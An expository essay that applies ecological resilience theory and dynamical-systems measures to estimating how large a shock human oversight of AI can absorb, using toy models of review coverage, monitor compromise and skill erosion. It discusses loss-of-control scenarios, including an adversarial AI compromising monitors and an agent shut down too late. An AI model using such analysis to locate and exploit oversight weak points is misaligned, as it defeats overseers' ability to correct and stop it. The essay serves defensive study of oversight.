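# Measuring the largest shock human control over AI can absorb

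## What it means for human control to absorb a shock

Ecological resilience is the amount of disturbance a system can take before it settles into a different state. A shallow lake can take in some fertiliser and stay clear, but beyond a certain amount it turns murky with algae, and it may stay murky long after farmers upstream cut back. We can also ask how much disturbance human control over AI can take. Organisations that use AI systems rely on monitors, which may be people, programs or other AI models, to check what those systems do. A shock here means a sudden change that weakens this oversight or strengthens the systems being overseen, such as the loss of half the review staff or the arrival of a much more capable model. The margin is the distance between present conditions and the point beyond which people would not get control back.

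No one has published a measurement of the largest shock a whole oversight system can absorb. The closest work is ecologists' theory, definitions of lost control from companies and research institutes, and mathematical models of how people lose skills when they rely on AI, but none of it gives a number for a real organisation.

### Two meanings of resilience

Ecologists use the word resilience for two different properties. *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (Holling, 1996) compares them. Engineering resilience is how strongly a system near its normal state resists disturbance and how fast it returns to that state. Ecological resilience applies far from that state and is measured by the size of the disturbance the system can absorb before different variables and processes take over its behaviour. If the system is pictured, as it usually is, as a ball in a valley, engineering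 resilience is how hard the ball is to move and how fast it rolls back to the bottom, while ecological resilience is how far someone can push it before it rolls over the ridge into the next valley.

A system can become more stable while losing its ability to absorb a shock. On the semi-arid grasslands of east and south Africa, wild herds once grazed in short, intense bursts. This held back the productive grasses that grazers prefer and periodically favored deep-rooted, drought-resistant grasses, so the land kept both. Ranchers replaced the bursts with steady, moderate grazing by cattle. The land became more productive in the short term, but the drought-resistant grasses declined, and woody shrubs could now take over after a drought that the old grassland would have survived. Holling reports the same sequence in forests and fisheries, where managers held one quantity steady while the system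 lost its ability to absorb shocks.

This is only an analogy for AI oversight, but it suggests that quick recovery from small disturbances is poor evidence of how a review team would handle large ones. A team that clears every routine alert within minutes has given almost no evidence of what would happen if alerts rose tenfold or half the reviewers left.

### A toy model of oversight

Mathematicians call the valley floor an attractor, a state or set of states that the system approaches from nearby starting points. *Resilience of Dynamical Systems* (Krakovská, Kuehn and Longo, 2021) defines the basin of attraction as the set of all starting points from which the system ends up at the attractor. A stable state is an attractor that consists of one unchanging condition, and the threshold is the edge of its basin.

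A one-line model makes these terms concrete. Let x be the share of an organisation's AI activity that people effectively oversee, from 0 to 1, and let it change over time according to

dx/dt = r·x(x − a)(1 − x).

The left side is the rate at which coverage changes. The number r scales that rate, and a is a threshold between 0 and 1. When x is above a, every factor is positive and coverage rises towards 1, which is full oversight; when x is below a, the middle factor is negative and coverage falls towards 0. Coverage stays constant if x is exactly a, but any small change sends it towards 0 or 1. The model therefore has two stable states, full oversight and none, and the basin of full oversight is every value of x above a.

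If a = 0.4, coverage can fall from 100% to just above 40% and still recover by itself, a margin of 60 percentage points. If r is 1 per month, coverage that has dropped to 70% takes a little under five months to return to 95%. Doubling r halves that time but leaves the margin at 60 points, because r affects how fast coverage changes but not whether it rises or falls.

Nor can an observer work out the margin from the speed of return alone. Close to full oversight, a small gap in coverage shrinks at the rate r(1 − a). An organisation with r = 1 and a = 0.4 closes small gaps at a rate of 0.6 per month. So does an organisation with r = 2 and a = 0.7, although its margin is only 30 points. Krakovská and colleagues make the general point: measures taken close to the attractor ignore the shape of the landscape further out, so they cannot reveal the largest shock the system would survive. (A change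 in recovery speed over time can still serve as a warning.)

All the values here are invented, and the model has one dimension where real oversight has many. The model is still useful for distinguishing a shock, which lowers x, from a change in conditions, which can raise a. This might happen when more AI work arrives for the same number of reviewers. If a drifts from 0.4 to 0.7 while coverage stays at 100%, the margin halves but the daily figures look normal. The ranchers' grassland lost its resilience in the same way before any drought came.

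### What counts as losing control

To apply this picture to human control, we have to say which state counts as control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the RAND research institute, defines loss of control as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI well enough, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets AI safety laws, defines it as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

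Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) add a time limit to the definition of losing control. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* analyses a generic AI company whose own AI agents write its code. In their definition, control is lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI-made changes in time to prevent serious harm. In one of their scenarios, the safety team orders the shutdown of an AI agent too late, after it has produced the harmful output.

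Together these definitions describe a controlled state in which people can notice what an AI system does, correct it and stop it, within a stated time. Noticing requires monitors that cover enough of the activity and report it faithfully. Correcting requires people who understand the work well enough to judge it and have the access to change it. Stopping requires a working switch and an organisation willing to use it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that all of this also takes capacity. For example, a company that can answer one information request on time may fail when a thousand arrive together.

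Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared published definitions of "loss of control", which differ on whether control can be regained. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, uses the term only when there is no clear path to regaining control, while the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that the loss is permanent.

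In the toy model, the disagreement is over whether the line that matters is the coverage an organisation requires, say 90%, or the 40% below which control cannreturn without outside help. At 50%, the organisation has left the controlled state, and on the European definition it may well have lost control, but it is still recovering on its own. At 30%, it needs outside help. The margin in the ecological sense is measured to the 40% line. In practice, organisations have barely defined the first line, which is the easier one to draw. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and OpenAI calls its loss-of-control risk tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself.

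### Does human control have a threshold at all?

The toy model has a threshold because its equation includes one. Whether human control has one is an open question. A threshold would require feedback, some process by which weak control becomes weaker still.

Unchecked work is the simplest candidate. As an illustration, suppose reviewers can check 100 pieces of AI work a day and 80 new ones arrive. Without feedback, the spare capacity of 20 a day eventually clears any backlog. Now suppose later work builds on errors in unchecked work, so that every 20 pieces in the backlog create one extra piece to check each day. The threshold is then a backlog of 400, which adds 20 pieces a day and uses up all the spare capacity. A backlog of 300 adds 15 a day and shrinks, while a backlog of 500 adds 25 and grows without end.

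Carlucci and colleagues describe such a loop. An AI agent writes code, reviewers accept it, and the agent later reads the accepted code as context for its next task. Over months, the tests and documentation that help reviewers tell normal from abnormal come to reflect the agent's judgements, including any systematic errors. Meanwhile, the volume of AI-written changes grows, but reviewers have no more attention to give them. Carlucci and colleagues derived the loop from public documents and say they have not confirmed it in practice.

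Dependence on an AI system would make people less willing to intervene. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes human controllers who recognise that they should take an AI system offline but do not, because revenue, critical services or their own reputations have come to depend on it. If loose control lets the system spread further, switching it off causes even greater losses.

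Fading skill has received the most mathematical treatment. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, treats people's ability to handle unfamiliar problems as a stock that grows with independent exploration and decays without it. The key assumption is that a strong stock rebuilds more readily than a weak one, since mentors and established routines help people learn. The simplest version of Battu's equation has the same shape as the toy model, with a high state, a state at zero and an unstable threshold between them. Its illustrative values put the high state at about 0.95 and the threshold at about 0.05 when people use no AI assistance. At an AI intensity of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, the high state is at 0.71 and the threshold at 0.29, so capacity has fallen by a quarter and the margin between it and the threshold by more than half. At 0.58 the two meet and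 the high state disappears. If a spell of heavy use pushes capacity below the threshold, withdrawing the AI does not restore it. Recovery requires rebuilding the skill directly or changing the conditions under which people learn.

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, finds a similar trap in a population whose members copy their more successful peers. Experts take up AI only if AI-assisted work has a higher payoff than expert work, which the model sets at 1. Once everyone has lost the skill, the population returns to independent work only if the payoff from AI falls below a much lower value, 0.32 in one standard setting. Between these two values, the outcome depends on the population's history. The point of return depends on how fast people relearn, not on how fast they forget. Lambiotte also finds that populations with the same AI use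 and the same average skill can end in opposite states, depending on who holds the skill, so a single coverage figure may not be enough to locate a threshold in the toy model.

These are models of people doing work without AI. Overseeing AI draws on many of the same skills, but nobody has fitted such a model to an oversight team. The trap also depends on the feedback being strong enough. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) includes an opposing force. As more people use similar AI tools, their output becomes alike and loses value, which discourages further use. In the basic version of the model, two stable states exist only if the pull of skill loss exceeds this crowding effect by a definite amount. Otherwise there is one equilibrium and no threshold. Battu also gets smooth recovery if the assumption about rebuilding is reversed,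 so that capacity regrows relatively fast when it is low. In oversight, weak control could lead to stronger control if a visible failure frightens a company into hiring reviewers or restricting its agents.

Another objection is that control comes in degrees and can vary from one subsystem to another. Stix and colleagues rank scenarios by severity and persistence. They distinguish deviations that people can contain fairly easily from "bounded" losses that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost, and reserve "strict" loss for permanent outcomes such as human extinction. The Institute for Security and Technology also uses graded levels in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, and expects loss of control to emerge gradually. But a gradual decline can still cross a threshold. Chin and colleagues go further and argue that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level.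 A company might lose track of what one coding agent is doing in one project but still be able to shut the agent off. On this view, it is a mistake to look for a single threshold for "human control", and each subsystem needs its own answer.

The pieces are not independent. Systems safety, a branch of engineering, treats accidents as failures to keep a whole system within safe bounds. Barrett and colleagues note that a system can do harm even when every component in a control loop works properly. Carlucci and colleagues give an example in which one set of company policies governs the developers, the AI agents, the code review and the monitoring. Exceptions to permissions pile up, staff remove alert rules that have never caught anything, and review requirements stay fixed while the volume of work grows. Each adjustment is reasonable, but each loosens control, until safeguards that once backed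 one another up let the same faults through. Carlucci and colleagues therefore set aside fault trees and similar methods, which trace an accident to broken parts. An estimate of the margin that multiplied together the failure rates of separate monitors would miss this kind of loss.

The case for a threshold therefore rests on loops that are credible, but no one has shown that any of them outweighs the opposing forces in a real oversight system. Quite possibly, only some subsystems have thresholds. The loop through unchecked code looks like the strongest candidate for producing one, because it could run within months and does not require anyone to lose a skill first.

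### Telling a threshold from a slow recovery

Removing the shock and checking whether control returns would separate the cases. Park, Kim and Han (2026) propose the same test for human skill in *The enrichment paradox*. In their model, skill collapses once AI reaches roughly 85% of expert human performance. They acknowledge that current evidence supports the rates at which skills decay but not the existence of the threshold.

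In the studies Park and colleagues collect, students who had practised with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower than a control group on exams without it. Experienced endoscopists, after 12 weeks of AI-assisted colonoscopy, had a 21% lower detection rate for precancerous growths when they worked without the AI. After long reliance on autopilots, 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness. Either ordinary forgetting or a fall past a threshold could produce such figures. Skill comes back after ordinary forgetting once people work without the AI again, but it stays low past a threshold. Park and colleagues offer as preliminary support the finding that students whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers showed no decline. That is good evidence that practice prevents a loss, but little evidence about whether a loss reverses once it has happened.

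For oversight, the test would be to track coverage after a monitoring outage or a surge of AI work ends, with no other repair. If coverage climbs back, the shock lay inside the basin, and any threshold lies further out. If coverage settles at a lower level even though the original conditions have returned, the shock crossed a threshold. Coverage that is still low after some months proves neither, because recovery from just inside the threshold is very slow. In the toy model with r = 1 per month, coverage takes about 19 months to climb from 41% to 95%, about four times as long as from 70%.

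The result also depends on what help the organisation sends. In the backlog example, temporary staff who can check ten more pieces a day raise the threshold from 400 to 600, so a backlog of 500 is recoverable only with their help. Anyone stating a margin therefore has to specify which planned response it includes.

Control that has no threshold can still be measured. Holling notes that if only one stable state exists, the only possible measures are those that apply near equilibrium, such as return time. An organisation can combine return time with a standard of performance by estimating the largest shock after which performance meets that standard within the time allowed. The reason for adding the standard comes from systems safety, where Barrett and colleagues consider control lost when a system leaves its safety bounds, whether or not it would later drift back.

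Suppose coverage must return to 90% within two months, and any gap closes at a proportional rate of 0.5 per month. The organisation can then lose up to 27 points of coverage and still meet the standard. If it doubles the recovery rate, it can lose up to 74. The margin here depends on the recovery rate, unlike in the toy model.

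## Stating the question and choosing a measure

A margin of 27 points of coverage can be interpreted only alongside the 90% standard and the two-month limit that define it. Ecologists state such choices first by asking "resilience of what to what?", the question Carpenter, Walker and colleagues (2001) posed in *From Metaphor to Measurement*, which compared farmed lake districts in North America with sheep country in Australia. Anyone who measures resilience has to say which state of the system they want to keep, which disturbance it should survive, and over what period. Martin (2004), in *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience*, adds the actions available to the system's managers and the cost of restoring it.

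### What to fix first

For oversight, this comes down to five choices, shown here with an invented example.

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| System | The review of code that one company's AI agents write |
| Shock and its unit | Loss of reviewers, as a percentage of normal working hours, for two weeks |
| Failure | Fewer than 90% of changes get a competent check before release |
| Time allowed for recovery | 30 days from the end of the shock |
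| Allowed responses | Borrowing up to five reviewers and slowing the agents, but not switching them off |

What counts as outside help depends on the choice of system. Carpenter and colleagues describe regions that survive a drought only because the state sends supplies. Each region looks resilient, but the state may not be resilient if many regions draw on the same supplies. Ten product teams at an AI company could name the same five engineers in their recovery plans. Each team's margin would hold if a fault struck only that team, but not if a fault in a shared model struck all ten.

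A shock should be described by its duration as well as its size. Krakovská and colleagues define a measure called persistence as either the longest time a system can bear a stress of a given strength or the strongest stress it can bear for a given time. In the earlier backlog example, where the threshold is 400 unchecked pieces, a team that starts with no backlog can lose half its reviewers for ten days and still recover when they return. If they are away for eleven days, the backlog passes 400 and keeps growing even after they return. Speed can also matter, because some systems adapt to a gradual change but fail if the same change comes quickly.

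The answer also depends on the time scale, because a change that helps at first can do harm later. Carpenter and colleagues note that iron axes helped early farming societies clear more forest and grow more food, but once the farmers had cleared too much, leaving fields fallow no longer restored the soil. Similarly, a company short of reviewers might meet its 30-day target by letting an AI model approve code, while its own staff lose the skill to judge code over the following year.

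A margin also needs a date because, as in the toy model, changing conditions can move the threshold. In Carpenter and colleagues' lake model, the margin depends on how much phosphorus, a nutrient in fertiliser, has built up in the sediment. With little phosphorus in the sediment, the lake returns to clear water from any starting point, so the margin is infinite. With a great deal, the lake turns murky from any starting point, so the margin is zero. At levels in between, the margin is a finite amount of extra phosphorus in the water.

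### What overseers may do

The basin depends on how overseers react to a shock. Ecology gives little help here because, as *A Mathematical Framework for Resilience* (2017) observes, its models of resilience usually have no controller. Carpenter and colleagues do not count a restored lake as resilient if managers must intervene continually to keep its water clear. That standard cannot apply to oversight, because oversight consists of intervention.

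Viability theory, a branch of mathematics about keeping a system within limits, treats the controller as part of the problem. The system changes according to

dx/dt = f(x, c),

where x is its condition and c is the overseers' action, which they choose from an allowed set. Let K be the set of acceptable conditions. The viability kernel of K contains every condition from which some sequence of allowed actions keeps the system in K for the whole period of interest. The capture basin of a target, which *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) defines alongside the kernel, contains every condition from which some sequence of allowed actions reaches the target in finite time. For recovery from a shock, the right target is the kernel and not the whole of K, because a system could re-enter K and then be unable to stay there.

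An ordinary basin of attraction describes a single response plan. Martin points out that analysts must choose the rule that links actions to conditions before they can compute it, and that this choice is often arbitrary. The capture basin covers every plan that the allowed actions permit, so it is at least as large as the basin for any one plan. The difference is what a better plan could gain. The capture basin is optimistic because it assumes that overseers find the right actions and take them in time. An organisation that wants to know what it would survive today should use the basin of the plan it has rehearsed.

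The list of allowed actions can determine whether a threshold exists. In the backlog example, adding temporary staff only raises the threshold. But if the company may pause its AI agents, reviewers can clear a backlog of any size, because during the pause no new work arrives and nothing more builds on the old errors. The pause belongs on the list only if managers would really order it. Barrett and colleagues describe controllers who leave a system running because too much depends on it, which is a reason to doubt that managers would.

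A system can be outside the kernel before anything has gone wrong. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) describes states from which a system can avoid failing at the next step but will still fail within a finite time. To find them, an algorithm in the paper starts with every pairing of a state and an action that does not fail at once. It then deletes any pairing that leads to a state with no remaining actions, and repeats this until no more pairings need deleting. A review team that meets each day's deadline by putting off the hardest checks could be in such a state.

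Once a system is outside the kernel, even the most severe allowed control fails. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021), which models a lake and a neighbouring farm, gives the remaining options: accept a lower standard, allow stronger actions, or change how the system behaves. For the reviewers, changing the system might mean stopping agents from building on unchecked code. If that halves the extra work, the threshold without temporary staff doubles from 400 to 800. Stronger actions are not always available. One type of lake in Martin's model stays murky even if farmers stop adding phosphorus, because only a negative input would clear it.

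Martin measures resilience as one divided by the minimum cost of recovering from the worst anticipated shock. If no allowed action restores the desired state in time, the cost is infinite and the resilience is zero. This measure suits an organisation that expects to recover and wants to know how much recovery would cost. *Extending the viability theory framework of resilience to uncertain dynamics* instead uses the highest probability, under any strategy, of reaching within the time limit a state in which the system is likely to stay acceptable.

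### Distance and probability

With a response plan fixed, the basin is a definite set and its size can be measured. Let A be the controlled state, B its basin, and x the condition just after a shock. Let ν be a probability distribution over the conditions that shocks might produce. Morr, Kuehn and Datseris (2026), in *Computing resilience measures in dynamical systems*, give these definitions among others:

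- The minimal critical shock, s_min, is the smallest distance from A to any possible x outside B.
- The maximal non-critical shock, s_max, is the largest distance from A to any possible x inside B.
- Basin stability is S = ν(B), the probability that the system returns to A.
- Finite-time basin stability is S_T = ν({x in B : τ(x) ≤ T}), where τ(x) is the time the system needs to come within a stated small distance of A. It is the probability of returning before the deadline T.

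If an adversary picks the shock, the minimal critical shock is the right measure, because the system is sure to survive anything smaller. Klinshov, Nekorkin and Kurths (2015), in *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems*, compare it to the largest voltage jump that a stabiliser is sure to withstand. The adversary could be an outside attacker or an AI system whose aims conflict with those of its overseers. If shocks arise by chance, as with staff illness or a failed data centre, basin stability is more useful, since shocks in the worst direction may be very rare.

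s_min and s_max can differ greatly. Krakovská and colleagues construct a basin shaped like a flower, with seven petals that extend to a distance of about 2 from the centre. In the gaps between the petals, the threshold comes within a distance ε of the centre. If ε is 0.01, a shock of just over 0.01 in the wrong direction pushes the system out of the basin, while one nearly 200 times as large along a petal does not. This is why s_max is a poor measure of safety. A company that has survived one enormous outage has shown that its s_max is large, but that is almost no evidence about its s_min.

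Measuring probability can also misidentify which shocks are more dangerous. Klinshov and colleagues studied a pendulum under a steady force, a common model of a generator on a power grid. Once the force exceeds about 0.15 in the model's units, the smallest push that reaches the threshold is a negative one. But by basin stability, positive pushes still appear more dangerous at every force they tried.

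The word "possible" in the definitions also matters. Krakovská and colleagues describe a one-dimensional system with thresholds at −ε and 1/ε on either side of the stable state. With ε = 0.1, the minimal critical shock is 0.1 if shocks can go either way, and 10 if they can only be positive. An analyst who wrongly rules out negative shocks could therefore overstate the margin a hundredfold. In oversight, the failure of a trusted monitor is an obvious example of a shock that an analyst might wrongly rule out.

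Basin stability has a similar weakness, because someone has to choose its distribution ν. The distribution can also shift together with the basin. In the lake model, more phosphorus in the surrounding soil shrinks the basin of clear water and makes large pulses of phosphorus more likely. More AI-written code could similarly use up a review team's spare capacity and make a large surge of faulty changes more likely.

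### An example with two shocks

Suppose a shock removes a share u of monitor coverage and compromises a share v of the monitors, so that they no longer do their job faithfully. Suppose also that oversight survives if

u/0.6 + v/0.2 < 1.

With these invented figures, oversight can withstand losing almost 60% of its coverage if no monitors are compromised, or having almost 20% of its monitors compromised if no coverage is lost. After losing 30% of its coverage, it can withstand the compromise of only 10% of its monitors.

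Before the shock, u and v are both zero, so the size of a shock is √(u² + v²). The nearest point on the threshold is u = 0.06, v = 0.18, at a distance of 0.19. An adversary whose shock is limited in size by this measure would mainly compromise monitors and slightly reduce coverage.

Now suppose the shock is random, with u and v independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.2. For a given u, oversight survives if v is below 0.2 − u/3. Since u averages 0.1, this limit averages 0.167, or five-sixths of the range of v, so basin stability is 83%. The largest survivable shocks in this range are close to u = 0.2, v = 0.13 and have a size of about 0.24, which is larger than the smallest fatal shock.

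A deadline for recovery reduces the size of the shock that oversight can absorb. Suppose recovery takes 1/(1 − m) weeks, where m is the left-hand side of the inequality, so that it takes longer as the shock approaches the threshold. With four weeks allowed, m can be at most 0.75. The share of shocks that oversight recovers from then drops from 83% to 58%, and the smallest shock that causes a failure drops from 0.19 to 0.14.

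Testing one shock at a time would give the correct limits of 60% and 20% but miss the interaction between shocks. A careless reader might then conclude that oversight survives every combination within those limits, when it fails in one case out of six.

The range of shocks matters as much as the threshold. Oversight survives every shock if u and v run only from 0 to 0.1, but only one in three if they run from 0 to 0.4. The oversight system is the same in each case, so a reader can learn very little from a report of "83% basin stability" that omits the distribution of shocks.

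Distance likewise depends on the choice of units. The figure of 0.19 depends on counting one percentage point of lost coverage the same as one point of compromised monitors, but the problem doesn't require equal weights. Morr and colleagues suggest a weighted distance for systems with unlike variables. If a point of compromise counts three times as much as a point of lost coverage, the size of a shock becomes √(u² + (3v)²). The minimal critical shock then rises to 0.42 and moves to u = 0.3, v = 0.1, so the most dangerous direction changes even though the threshold does not. Basin stability stays at 83% under the same change of scale if the analyst also rescales the distribution.

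The best weights come from the problem. Against an adversary, a natural unit is the cost of an attack. Costs usually add up, so the total is u plus some multiple of v rather than the square root of a sum of squares. In this example, the cheapest attack then uses a single method. It compromises 20% of the monitors if a point of compromise costs less than three times a point of lost coverage, and knocks out 60% of coverage if it costs more. The mixed attack at u = 0.06, v = 0.18 resulted from the distance formula. If nobody can justify a set of weights, it is safer to publish the threshold as a curve, or to give a separate margin for each kind of shock with a warning about combinations.

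### Disturbances that do not stop

Distance and basin stability both describe a single blow followed by quiet. Many disturbances to oversight never stop, such as daily swings in workload and staffing. For these, a common measure is the mean exit time,

T_exit = E[first time at which x leaves B],

where E stands for the average over all the random paths the system might take. Exit times often follow a roughly exponential distribution. In that case, a mean of ten years still leaves a chance of nearly 10% that control fails within the first year, so the mean alone can sound more reassuring than it should.

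Recovery speed matters much more here than after a single shock. In the toy model under weak random noise of strength σ, the mean exit time is roughly proportional to exp(2H/σ²), where H is the area under the recovery-rate curve between the threshold and full coverage. With a = 0.4, σ = 0.1 and time in months, raising the recovery rate r from 1 to 2 leaves the margin at 60 points but increases this exponential factor from about 150 to about 24,000.

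Lindner and Hellmann (2018), in *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions*, argue that the usual idea of a basin loses its meaning under continuing noise, because a long enough run of bad luck can carry the system away from any starting point. They propose measuring the expected share of time that the system spends in a chosen set of states, up to a stated horizon. A company could score each starting condition by the share of the next twelve months it expects to spend in the controlled state. The calculation takes no more computing than basin stability and does not require knowing where the threshold is.

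Steady pressure in one direction requires another measure, intensity of attraction, which is the weakest sustained push that could drive the system out of its basin. Krakovská and colleagues discuss two one-dimensional systems with the same distance to the threshold and the same return time. One recovers at a top speed of 0.32 and the other at 0.25. A constant push of 0.3 leaves the first with a stable state but drives the second over the threshold. For a review team, a sustained push might be a permanent rise in the number of changes per day.

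Engineers who design feedback loops ask a related question about changes to the loop itself. A feedback loop, such as a thermostat's, measures the gap between a target and the current state and acts to close it. Its stability margin is the smallest change to the loop that makes it unstable, so that gaps grow instead of shrinking. Krakovská and colleagues list an equivalent measure, distance to bifurcation, which they describe as a distance to the threshold in the system's parameter space.

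Delay is the most familiar way to destabilise a loop, and oversight has plenty of it. Let y be the gap between the error rate of a company's AI agents and its target. Overseers tighten or relax restrictions in proportion to the gap in their latest report, which is τ weeks old:

dy/dt = −k·y(t − τ).

This loop is stable only if kτ is below π/2, or about 1.57. With k = 0.5 per week and reports two weeks old, kτ is 1, so the gap swings above and below zero but dies away. The swings grow if reports become more than about 57% slower, making them over 3.1 weeks old, or if overseers react more than about 57% more strongly, because overseers then keep correcting a problem that has already gone. If both increase together, about 25% each is enough. A company that responds to an incident by ordering harsher corrections and longer investigations would raise both k and τ, and could make the loop unstable.

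Stability margins are a good measure for lasting changes in how oversight works, such as slower reports or a new escalation rule, but they do not give the width of the basin. In the equation, overseers correct a gap of any size in proportion, whereas real teams run out of capacity. A loop with a comfortable stability margin could therefore still fail after one large shock.

### Estimating the measures by sampling

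In anything but the simplest model, analysts have to estimate these quantities by simulation. For basin stability, they draw N shocks from the distribution, run the model after each one, and count the share p that returns. The standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/N).

In the two-shock example, where the true value is 83%, an estimate from 1,000 simulated shocks has an error of 1.2 percentage points. With 20 shocks, which might be a realistic number of live exercises, the error is 8 points. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (Schultz, Menck and colleagues, 2016) stresses that the error does not depend on how many variables the system has. This is a great advantage for a system as complicated as an oversight team.

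Rare failures are harder to measure. If one shock in 1,000 is fatal, an analyst needs about 10,000 samples to estimate that rate to within roughly 30% of its value. The formula also gives an error of zero if every sampled shock is survivable, even though the sample may have missed fatal ones.

Random sampling is a bad way to find the minimal critical shock. The smallest fatal shock in a sample can never be smaller than the true minimum, so the estimate errs towards overstating the margin. The error gets worse as variables multiply. Klinshov and colleagues show that, for random shocks of fixed size q slightly above s_min, the share that is fatal shrinks roughly as

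(q − s_min)^((n − 1)/2),

where n is the number of variables. Cutting the excess q − s_min to a tenth reduces the fatal share about threefold with two variables, but 100,000-fold with eleven. A random shock just over the limit will then almost never break the system, although a well-designed one can. A team could pass thousands of random drills at a shock size that an intelligent adversary could exploit.

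A directed search does better. Klinshov and colleagues enlarge a shock until the system fails to return, find the boundary by repeated halving, and then move along it towards the stable state until the distance stops shrinking. The search can get stuck at a point that is only locally the nearest, so they restart it from many places. In *An optimisation approach for analysing nonlinear stability*, Kerswell, Pringle and Willis (2014) instead fix the size of the shock and look for the direction that carries the system furthest from its starting state after a set time. They then raise the size until the result suddenly jumps, which shows that a shock has crossed the threshold. Researchers have used this approach on simulated fluid flows with 100,000 to a million variables.

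In a simple example from Kerswell and colleagues, tiny disturbances grow most in the direction at 48 degrees, while the smallest shock that crosses the threshold lies at 90 degrees. Small drills may therefore direct attention to the wrong weakness. All these searches also cross the threshold repeatedly, which is harmless in a model but not in a working company.

The shape of the boundary also limits what can be measured. Some systems have fractal boundaries, which look equally tangled at every magnification. Schultz and colleagues simulated a driven pendulum with such a boundary and varied the numerical precision. Some individual shocks then led to a different final state, but the share of shocks leading to each state mostly stayed within one standard error. Basin stability was therefore still usable, although no one could have said confidently whether a particular shock near the boundary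 was safe. The directed search of Klinshov and colleagues relies on a smooth boundary and would need changes to work on a fractal one.

Sampling can fail altogether when basins are riddled, meaning that every survivable condition has fatal ones arbitrarily close to it. In an example from Schultz and colleagues, the estimates varied by up to 50% depending on the precision of the arithmetic. They recommend running the estimate at two levels of precision and comparing the difference between the two results with the sampling error. If the difference is larger, more samples will not help.

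No one has mapped the boundary of a real oversight system, so its shape is unknown. In exercises, the equivalent of numerical precision is how exactly the organisers can reproduce a shock. They could repeat a shock with small variations, such as making the same number of reviewers absent but choosing different people. If the outcome keeps changing, the number of absent reviewers does not fully describe the shock, and the specification needs another variable, such as which skills are missing.

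## Why the threshold is hard to observe without crossing it

Repeated shocks would reveal an oversight team's threshold only if some of them pushed the team past it. Engineers can load a sample of cable until it snaps because they have more cable, but a company has only one oversight system and needs it every day. The company therefore has to rely on indirect evidence, such as how the team recovers from small shocks or how AI models behave in tests.

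### What small shocks leave out

In the toy model, two companies can close small gaps in coverage equally fast and still have different margins. Suppose one has r = 1 and a = 0.4, which gives a margin of 60 points, and another has r = 3 and a = 0.8, which gives a margin of 20. If each loses 2 points of coverage in a drill, the first halves the gap in about 37 days and the second in about 38, a difference that everyday swings in workload would hide.

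Larger drills show the difference between the two companies. After a loss of 10 points, the first halves the gap in 1.4 months and the second in 2.0 months. After a loss of 25 points, only the first recovers. Drills become both more informative and more dangerous as they approach the threshold.

A drill can also turn out larger than its organisers planned. Morr and colleagues define maximal amplification as the largest factor by which a small disturbance can grow before it dies away. A small disturbance cannot grow in the toy model, which has only one variable, but real oversight has many. If a few reviewers are absent, their colleagues might become overloaded and fall behind too. If the factor were 3 and still held for a loss of 10 points, the loss would briefly reach 30. A drill half the size of the second company's margin would then push it across its threshold.

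### Slowing recovery as a warning

Tracking recovery speed over time makes it more informative. If r stays at 1 while a rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the rate at which small gaps close falls from 0.6 to 0.2 per month. As a approaches 1, the rate falls to zero and full oversight stops being stable. This pattern is known as critical slowing down, and Morr and colleagues call it perhaps the most popular indicator of changing resilience.

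Researchers can look for slowing recovery without staging a shock, because small random disturbances affect every system. When recovery slows, the effects of these disturbances last longer and accumulate. In the toy model, when coverage is nearly full and the noise is steady, a fall in the recovery rate from 0.6 to 0.2 per month triples the variance of coverage and raises the correlation between one month's coverage and the next from 0.55 to 0.82.

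Ecologists tried this on a whole lake in an experiment published in 2011. Over three years they added predatory fish to one lake and left a neighbouring lake alone. The warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. This is good evidence that the effect exists outside models. But the ecologists knew a shift was coming, because they were causing it, and they had an untouched lake for comparison. A company watching its own reviewers has neither advantage. Morr and colleagues warn that many theoretical and practical problems make such indicators hard to apply to real systems.

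One problem is that recovery can slow for reasons unrelated to the threshold. If new paperwork cuts r from 1 to 1/3 while a stays at 0.4, the closing rate falls from 0.6 to 0.2, just as before, but the margin is still 60 points. Failing to detect a shrinking margin is a worse error. Suppose faster review tools raise r from 1 to 3 while growing dependence on AI agents raises a from 0.4 to 0.8. The margin shrinks from 60 points to 20, but the closing rate stays at 0.6.

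Short records make both errors more likely. With two years of monthly figures, the standard error of a correlation near 0.55 is about 0.17, so a company could miss a real rise to 0.82 or mistake noise for one. Even a fairly accurate warning sign gives mostly false alarms if few teams are in danger. Suppose 20 of 1,000 review teams are close to their thresholds, and the sign appears in 80% of those and 10% of the others. It flags 16 teams correctly and 98 wrongly, so about one alarm in seven is right.

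A run of bad luck can push a system across a fixed threshold, and in the record the last part of that run looks like rising variance and failing recovery. Researchers who study only records that end in collapse will therefore find apparent warnings even where the threshold never moved. A fair test also needs records of systems that fluctuated in the same way and survived, but people seldom document those cases.

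Slowing recovery can warn of a threshold only if the threshold draws nearer gradually. If a company with a = 0.4 loses 65 points of coverage overnight, it crosses the threshold with no earlier change in its recovery speed. Many shocks to oversight are this sudden, including the release of a much stronger model or the discovery that a trusted monitor has been missing a whole class of errors. Tracking recovery speed takes little effort and is worth doing, but a steady speed is no reason to believe the margin is large.

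### One attempt at a moving target

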